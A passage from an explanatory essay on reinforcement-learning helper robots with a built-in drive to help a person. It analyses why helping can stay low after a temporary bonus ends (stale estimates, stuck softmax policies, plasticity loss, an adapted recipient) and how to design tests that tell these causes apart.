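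A robot that estimates the recipient's empowerment or choice from its own records can also misjudge its drive because the bonus has kept it in one place, even if it infers nothing from the bonus itself.

In the grid experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the helper used its running counts of past moves to calculate where the recipient could be several steps later if the helper stayed put. These counts are reliable only for situations the helper has seen often enough.

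Suppose our robot keeps its latest 1,000 records of where the recipient went. At first, many of them come from times when the garden door was open and she was equally likely to end up in any of eight cells. That is 3 bits of choice, compared with 1 bit when the garden door is shut. Then, for a month, the bonus applies only to the kitchen door, and the robot spends that time there. By the end of the month, only four of the 1,000 records come from times when the garden door was open.

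Four records can show at most four different cells, so the estimate for the open garden door can't exceed $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Opening the door now seems to add at most 1 bit, when it really adds 2. If 2 bits are worth 0.6 to the robot, opening the door now seems worth 0.3 or less, which is below the 0.4 for its own work. Although the bonus was for other help, it would lead a greedy robot to leave this door shut after the bonus ends, and so never collect the records that would correct the estimate.

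An estimate can also be too high, particularly when a neural network extrapolates to unfamiliar situations. This error tends to correct itself, as an inflated value estimate does.

Neither of the two main papers on learned drives measured such an error. In the larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the recipient's own policy to keep the quality of the estimator from affecting their results. In the game of tag, they still had to take the median over five networks because the figure from a single network varied too much. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which uses contrastive networks instead of counts, evaluates the estimates by how much reward the simulated person obtained with the helper's assistance. But a helper can do well with a poor estimate if the estimate ranks the common situations correctly. Neither team added a bonus and then withdrew it.

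In one mildly reassuring check, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the helper and the recipient together from scratch, so the recipient's behaviour kept changing while the helper was counting. The helper ended up behaving just as it had with a fully trained recipient, both at the door and in the dead-end corridor. However, the grid was tiny and the helper took a random action 10% of the time throughout training, so it probably kept visiting every part of the grid. A robot with a strong bonus at one door might not keep visiting other places.

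### Protecting the drive, and what it costs

The simplest protection is to freeze the model behind the drive before the month begins. The robot would still learn how to act, but it would calculate the drive from the old model, so the same situation would earn the same reward afterwards. But the recipient can change during the month. If she gets a dog and wants the garden door kept shut, a robot with a frozen model would keep opening it. The designer could let the model learn as usual and restore a saved copy when the bonus ends, but that would also erase whatever the robot had correctly learned about her.

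Freezing the model would immediately eliminate curiosity rather than preserve it, because the reward comes from improvements in the model and a frozen model doesn't improve. Restoring an old copy would bring the curiosity back, but the agent would lose what it had learned since that copy was saved.

A designer worried only about misread offers can use a narrower remedy, which is to program the robot not to treat the bonus as evidence. In the calculation above, an offer would then multiply the odds by 1 instead of by a half, so the drive would stay at 0.6. The robot could still learn from everything else the recipient does. This setting is right if the manufacturer chooses homes by lottery, although the manufacturer then can't direct its money to the homes where robots help least. If the recipient pays the bonus, the robot would ignore her attempt to show how much the help means to her. A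 better model would treat the two payers differently, but the robot would need to know who is paying.

Telling the robot to disregard the offer doesn't supply the missing records from the garden door. To get them, the robot has to keep opening that door during the month, even though only the kitchen door earns the bonus. If it did so on 50 of its 1,000 opportunities, its estimate would fall short of 3 bits by only about a tenth of a bit on average. Each of those openings earns 0.6 instead of 1.6, so the robot would give up 50 of a possible 1,000 units of bonus. The recipient would lose something only if she needed the garden door less than the kitchen door on those occasions.

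An experiment by Boedecker and colleagues shows that straying from a rewarded route can be useful, but that the right amount is hard to set. After 200 episodes, they stopped rewarding a version of the playroom goal that the agent could reach in as few as three steps, and kept rewarding another version that took three times as many. An agent without curiosity almost never reached the goal that was still rewarded. An agent with curiosity reached it more often because it had seen more of the playroom. But with too few random actions, even the curious agent missed the longer route, and with too many, it couldn't carry out what it had learned. A household helper's random actions would also include opening doors that people wanted shut.

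## When the reward recovers but the behaviour does not, and how to tell

Suppose the household robot's designer has used a fixed sum and frozen the model behind the drive. When the month of bonuses ends, the robot earns the same reward in every situation as it did before the bonuses began. It should go back to its earlier behaviour if it relearns from this reward and if the recipient and her house have not changed. Either condition can fail while the drive is intact, and to the recipient it will look as if the drive has faded.

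### A robot that has become too certain

Up to now the robot has mostly kept a value estimate for each action and chosen by comparing them. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the chances of the actions directly. In the simplest version, each action $a$ has a preference $\theta(a)$, the softmax rule turns the preferences into chances $\pi(a)$, and each update is

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\, \pi(a)\left[r(a) - \bar{r}\right]$$

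where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward under the current chances and $\eta$ is the step size. An action that earns more than the average gains preference, but only in proportion to how often the robot already chooses it. A robot that almost never opens the kitchen door therefore learns very slowly that it should.

This matters when the bonus has drawn the robot away from useful help, as in token helping. Suppose the robot can open only the kitchen door, worth 0.6, or the seldom-used cupboard, worth 0.1 plus a bonus of 1. It starts by opening the kitchen door 90% of the time. With a step size of 0.4, 1,000 updates with the bonus reduce this to about 0.3%. When the bonus stops, the gap between the two rewards is still 0.5, but now in favour of the kitchen door, so the change reverses at the same speed and takes about another 1,000 updates. The robot opens the kitchen door less than 10% of the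 time for roughly the first 930 of these, then gets back to 90% within the last 70.

With a table of value estimates and a step size of 0.1, seven unpaid cupboard openings were enough, and neither the length nor the size of the bonus mattered much. Here both matter. A year of bonuses takes a year to undo. If the bonus is 2, the gap during the bonus is three times the gap afterwards, so recovery takes three times as long as the bonus lasted. (These calculations assume that the robot knows each action's average reward. A real robot learns from the doors it happens to open, and at 0.3% that means one kitchen door in several hundred choices, so its recovery would also depend on luck.)

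A third option can make the delay much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes an agent with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, that starts out choosing the worst one 94% of the time. If it starts out choosing the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If it instead starts with the best at 1% and the second-best at 5%, it needs more than 7,000 updates to get close.

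Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why. The worst action pulls the average reward down, so the second-best action beats the average by almost as much as the best one does. The agent chooses the second-best action five times as often as the best, so its preference for the second-best grows faster. Soon it almost always chooses that action and hardly ever tries the best. If the robot's own work were worth nearly as much as the kitchen door, the same thing could happen after a month of token helping. The robot would quickly abandon the cupboard, turn to its own work and stay there for thousands of updates, as if it had stopped caring about the recipient.

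The 2020 paper also proves that this kind of learner eventually reaches the best policy, whatever its starting point. So the recovery argument holds in the long run in this setting, but the recipient may have moved out before the learner recovers. Mei and Osband propose a different update, which gives more weight to actions that are both rare and better than average. It escaped far sooner from the same starting point.

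Another remedy is to make the robot less certain when its rewards change. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, raise the weight on random exploration when an agent's prediction errors suggest that its world has shifted. In their analysis, the cost of a given weight $\lambda$ is

$$C_1 \frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2 \lambda$$

where $\xi$ measures how far the best policy has moved and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is the cost of clinging to the old policy, and the second is the cost of acting at random. The total is lowest when $\lambda$ is proportional to the square root of $\xi$, so a shift four times as large calls for twice as much exploration. Their agents recovered faster from abrupt changes, which included changes of goal. A manufacturer wouldn't even need to detect the change, since it knows the day on which it will withdraw the bonus.

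More randomness isn't always enough. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models stalled in training even though a different algorithm could have taken them further, and encouraging varied output did not solve the problem on its own.

Learners that keep value estimates can also become slow to change. Suppose the robot's estimate for the cupboard is a plain average of all the rewards it has received from opening it. After 1,000 openings with the bonus, it takes about 1,000 openings without it to bring the average below 0.6. Boedecker and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple simulated feeding task, where an agent pressed a lever and then went to a food tray. The agent generally adapted quickly if the food lost its value after 20 rounds of training, but was slow to change if this happened after 200. They add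 that in their larger playroom task, where the agent forgot almost nothing, it would almost ignore new experience after long training.

### Overwritten estimates

A neural network stores all its estimates in the same set of weights, so learning about one door can change what it predicts for another. This usually helps, because a robot that has learned about nine doors should have some idea about the tenth. But after a month of token helping, the same sharing can make the robot give up on useful help.

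Suppose each correction to the estimate for one door moves the estimates for other doors half as far and leaves the estimate for the robot's own work unchanged. During the month, this causes no lasting errors. As the estimate for the cupboard rises, the estimate for the kitchen door rises too, so the robot tries the kitchen door and corrects the error. By the end of the month, the estimates are right: 1.1 for the cupboard, 0.6 for the kitchen door and 0.4 for the robot's own work.

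After the bonus stops, the robot keeps opening the cupboard, and the cupboard's estimate falls towards 0.1, which also lowers the kitchen door's estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the cupboard is at 0.38 after 12 openings and the kitchen door is at 0.24, although opening the kitchen door would still earn 0.6. The robot's own work now has the highest estimate, so a greedy robot switches to it and never discovers that the kitchen door's estimate is too low. With the softmax rule at a temperature of 0.2, the robot still opens the kitchen door 19% of the time, so it can correct the estimate.

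These numbers come from an invented network, and real networks generalise less neatly, but designers take the risk seriously. Chen and colleagues train two policies that share part of a network, one on the game score and the other on the score plus a curiosity reward. They warn that improving one policy can make the other worse, and they add a second training objective to prevent this.

Our robot's designer could do something similar by continuing to train the network on stored records of the kitchen door. The program would have to remove the bonus from any stored records of the cupboard, or the robot would keep learning that the cupboard is worth 1.1.

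### Networks that learn less well

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* gives the best-known demonstration in reinforcement learning, using a simulated ant-like robot that learns to walk. The floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, so the ant had to relearn its gait each time. With PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

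In another run of the experiment, the friction stayed the same for 50 million steps. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become inactive. A helper could therefore stop helping because it had trained for a very long time, whether or not it had ever received a bonus. A control that never received the bonus but trained for just as long should decline too, so the comparison would correctly show no undermining.

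It is less clear whether adding and removing a bonus would itself cause such a loss. In the ant experiment, the floor changed but the reward function did not. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) switched agents between Atari games, which differ in their rewards as well as everything else, and those agents also lost the ability to learn good policies. But they faced a sequence of different games, while our robot faces two changes to one part of its reward. According to *Plasticine* (2025), the loss gets worse the more the environment changes, and according to the ant paper, it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. After a single month of bonuses, we should probably suspect the other explanations first.

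However, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found plasticity loss most pronounced early in training. If this carries over to helpers, a bonus given from the robot's first day could do more damage than one added after its behaviour has settled.

Some of what looks like lost ability may be lost exploration. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that draw each motor command at random from a bell curve. Training tends to narrow the curve, and they prove that learning becomes unstable as its width approaches zero. They repeated the ant experiment and recorded the width. One known remedy, a penalty on large network weights combined with a retuned optimiser, kept the curve wide. Ordinary PPO did about as well without the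 remedy when they gave it the same widths.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints and let it continue learning. The change was again physical, and the reward stayed the same. Agents whose width they had reset to its starting value solved the new task within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm, these agents scored an average of 0.045 over 50 targets, while the alternatives scored about −0.01.

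Researchers still disagree about why networks lose the ability to learn and how to remedy it. The ant paper reports the best results for a method that keeps reinitialising the network's least-used units. Grieco and colleagues found that this method earned 20% less than the weight penalty alone once they switched off the randomness in the final policies. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that several methods developed for other settings failed in theirs, sometimes doing worse than no remedy. *AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause remains unknown, and so measures the loss indirectly, by how well an agent performs. To tell whether a helper has lost its ability to learn, we have to compare it with one that has a fresh network, because looking inside its own network can't settle the question.

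### Keeping the bonus in a separate estimate

Much of the delay after the bonus ends comes from storing the drive and the bonus in a single number. The robot has to unlearn an estimate of 1.1 for the cupboard, although it could have known all along that 1 of this came from the bonus. A designer can avoid this by training two estimates and adding them up to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{drive}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a)$$

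*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* splits its value estimates between curiosity and the game score in much the same way. For our robot, the drive's estimates are 0.6 for the kitchen door and 0.1 for the cupboard, and the bonus's estimates are 0 for the door and 1 for the cupboard. When the bonus ends, the program sets every bonus estimate to zero, so the robot's next choice is the kitchen door.

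This works less well when one choice leads to another. Suppose the cupboard is in the study, next to a balcony door that earns 0.8 from the drive. From the hall, the robot can enter the study or open the kitchen door. During the month, it always opened the cupboard when it entered the study, so it estimated the drive's reward for going there at only 0.1. With the bonus estimates gone, the robot compares 0.1 with 0.6 and opens the kitchen door, although it could now earn 0.8 in the study.

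The designer can fix this by training the drive's estimates with Q-learning on the drive's reward alone. The estimates then describe the most drive reward the robot could get, whatever it actually did that month, and entering the study is worth 0.8. But as Yuan points out, the policy still determines which estimates Q-learning updates. If the robot never tried the balcony door, it has no reliable estimate for that door.

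The method also requires the two rewards to arrive separately and combine as a sum. If the total were capped, for instance, the two estimates would no longer add up to the correct value. Deleting the bonus estimates changes the robot's behaviour immediately only if the robot chooses directly from its estimates. A policy gradient robot stores its preferences separately from any value estimates, so after the deletion it still prefers the cupboard and has to unlearn that preference update by update.

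### A recipient who has changed

The recipient may also have adapted to the robot during the month, in which case the robot's environment after the bonus differs from the one before it. We found no experiment that measures this for a withdrawn helping bonus, so we reason from the reward formulas below.

Suppose the robot's helping drive gives it a reward of 0.6 each time it opens the kitchen door and the recipient goes through. Walking to the door lowers the recipient's own reward by 0.3, and getting into the kitchen raises it by 1, so she goes only if she expects the robot to open the door more than 30% of the time. The robot uses a softmax to choose between opening the kitchen door, opening the cupboard and doing its own work. At first it opens the kitchen door 69% of the time, and she goes. During a month of token helping, that rate drops to 7%, and she stops going.

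After the bonus ends, the robot learns that the cupboard is worth 0.1 again. But opening the kitchen door earns nothing, because nobody is waiting. The robot opens it about 10% of the time, only because the softmax rule leaves some room for chance. That is too seldom to bring the recipient back, so she has no reason to walk to the door and the robot has no reason to open it. Each is responding sensibly to the other, and this can last indefinitely even though the drive's formula and weight have not changed. More random exploration by the robot would help only if it opened the door often enough for her to notice.

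A drive based on what the recipient can do would avoid this problem, because an open door adds to the places she could reach whether or not she goes there. The robot would return to 69%, and she would probably find the door open eventually.

She could change in other ways too. If she has come to rely on the robot and no longer opens doors herself, each shut door limits her more, and a drive based on her freedom rewards the robot more for opening it. The robot would then help more than before, which a researcher might mistake for a benefit of the bonus. If she stopped asking for help because the robot always came, a robot in an assistance game may take her silence as a sign that she doesn't want help. She may also have learned to exploit the robot by calling it away from the cleaning to open doors she could easily open herself, and a robot that gives her reward a high weight will keep coming.

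None of this can happen if the recipient's behaviour is fixed, as with the frozen policies that Franzmeyer and colleagues used. Researchers could run the add-and-remove test first with a frozen recipient and then with one that learns. If helping is lost only when the recipient learns, the loss comes from the helper and recipient adapting to each other.

When the robot and its recipient have both learned, swapping partners can show which of them changed. At the end of the test, the researchers pair the robot that had the bonus with the control robot's recipient, and the control robot with the other recipient. They switch off learning so that no one adapts during the measurement. The robot that had the bonus has changed if helping is low only in the first pair, and its original recipient has changed if helping is low only in the second. A mixed result would mean that both have changed.

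### Designing the test

Comparison with a control that never received the bonus can show that the bonus reduced helping, but not why. Adding two more helpers makes it possible to distinguish between the explanations.

One robot has no drive and only ever receives the bonus, so it shows what pure habit looks like in the same house. With our usual numbers and a bonus for the right door, a softmax robot without a drive opens the door 95% of the time at the end of the month. After ten doors without the bonus, it is down to 44%, while a robot with a drive is still at 94%. In the long run, the robot without a drive falls to 12%, the rate at which it would open the door by chance when doing so earns nothing and its own work earns 0.4. A tested helper that settles at 12% has probably lost its drive or never had one, unless it has become stuck.

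The other trains a fresh network from scratch on the tested helper's current reward function. If the fresh network learns to help as much as the control that never received the bonus, the reward still favours helping, and the tested helper has failed to relearn. If the fresh network also helps less, the reward has changed. The ant paper made the same kind of comparison in image recognition, where one network learned to distinguish a growing set of categories, five more at a time. At first it beat networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The networks trained from scratch were needed to separate this loss from the effect of the task getting harder.

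The "current reward function" includes the drive's weight, any model of the recipient that the drive depends on, and any running averages in the combination rule, so all of these must be copied. For example, if the rule compares each reward with past rewards, a newcomer that starts with the old average may turn away from doors just as the tested helper did, while one that starts with a new average will help. Researchers should therefore train both. They also need to train several newcomers in each condition, because a network sometimes fails to learn even from a good reward.

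The researchers then take three kinds of measurement:

- They count help, leaving out token help, just after the bonus ends and again once behaviour has settled.
- They present a fixed set of situations before and after the bonus, and record the number that the drive assigns to each.
- They vary the reward for the robot's own work, to see how much of it the robot will give up for the recipient.

The last phase has to be long, because a policy gradient helper may need at least as much time to recover as it spent with the bonus, and its helping may hardly rise until near the end of that recovery. A reasonable plan is to run this phase for several times the length of the bonus period, then reset the helper's exploration to its starting level, as Grieco and colleagues did with their arm. If helping returns soon after the reset, the helper had only stopped exploring.

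The test also needs more than one robot per group. If each robot helps about 73% of the time and we watch 100 choices by each, we need around 13 robots per group for a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. This assumes that the robots' results differ only by chance. Separately trained networks usually differ by much more, which is why the ant experiments averaged over 30 or 100 runs.

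### Reading the results

The table shows what to expect in each case. The "control" never received the bonus, and the "newcomer" is the helper trained from scratch on the current reward function.

| Diagnosis | Just after the bonus | In the long run | Drive's output in the fixed situations | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact drive | Above the control, or below it after token helping | Same as the control | Unchanged | Helps as much as the control |
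| Weakened drive | Can be above or below the control | Below the control | Lower, or unchanged with a lower weight | Helps less than the control |
| Stuck policy | Usually below the control | Below the control for as long as it is stuck | Unchanged | Helps as much as the control |
| No drive | Helps out of habit if the bonus rewarded the right act | Same as the helper that was only paid | Nothing to measure | Doesn't help beyond chance |
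| Changed recipient | Depends on how she has changed | Can be above or below the control | Unchanged | Matches the control only with the original recipient |

We can't tell from the first two columns of results whether the drive has weakened or the policy is stuck, because both leave the helper below the control, so we also need the newcomer. If we compared a robot built without a drive to a copy of itself that never received the bonus, we would see no lasting undermining, since the copy doesn't help either.

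More than one diagnosis can apply to the same helper. Its drive may have weakened slightly while its policy is also stuck. If so, the newcomer would help more than the tested helper but less than the control, and the size of each gap would roughly show how much each problem contributes.

The table contains predictions because we found no published test that adds and then removes a bonus for a helper whose drive concerns another agent. We based them on the formulas and on experiments with agents that were walking, reaching, playing games or exploring.

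### Undermining as evidence of a drive

If a child or a robot helps less after a bonus than a never-paid control, it didn't necessarily have an inner motive to help, and if it doesn't help less, it may still have had one. This holds even though payment in the psychological experiments seems to undermine helping only where there was such a motive.

The second half of this inference fails for artificial helpers. A robot whose reward is a fixed sum has a built-in drive, yet it shows no lasting undermining if it relearns properly in an unchanged house. Finding no undermining would be evidence against a drive only if drives usually led to undermining, which depends on the combination rule and the learning algorithm.

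Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all helpers have a drive, and that a bonus undermines helping in 25% of those with a drive and 5% of those without. If a helper shows no undermining, the probability that it has a drive drops only from 50% to 44%. If it does show undermining, the probability rises to 83%. With these figures, undermining is much stronger evidence for a drive than its absence is against one.

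But even the positive result doesn't show what the motive was. If a control robot that never received the bonus helps more than one that did, the control must have had some reason to act that didn't depend on the bonus, but that reason may have nothing to do with the recipient. Suppose opening the kitchen door lets in sunlight that charges the robot's battery, which gives it a reward of 0.6. A month of bonuses for the cupboard could leave this robot stuck in the same way as one with a helping drive, and the recipient would lose the same amount of help. The curious agent that Boedecker and colleagues built showed undermining even though there was nobody in its playroom to help.

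Undermining also doesn't show that the motive became weaker. A stuck policy, an overwritten estimate or a recipient who has stopped coming to the door can each cause undermining while the motive stays the same. The same uncertainty applies to the toddlers who had earned cubes.

In those experiments, the best evidence that children are motivated to help without a reward is that those who never received one helped anyway. The drop in helping among the rewarded children shows how easily a reward can disturb this motive. With a robot, too, it makes more sense to test for a drive to help directly, by checking whether it keeps helping without a bonus while it is still learning, whether it gives up other rewards to help, and whether it stops when its help no longer makes a difference to the recipient.
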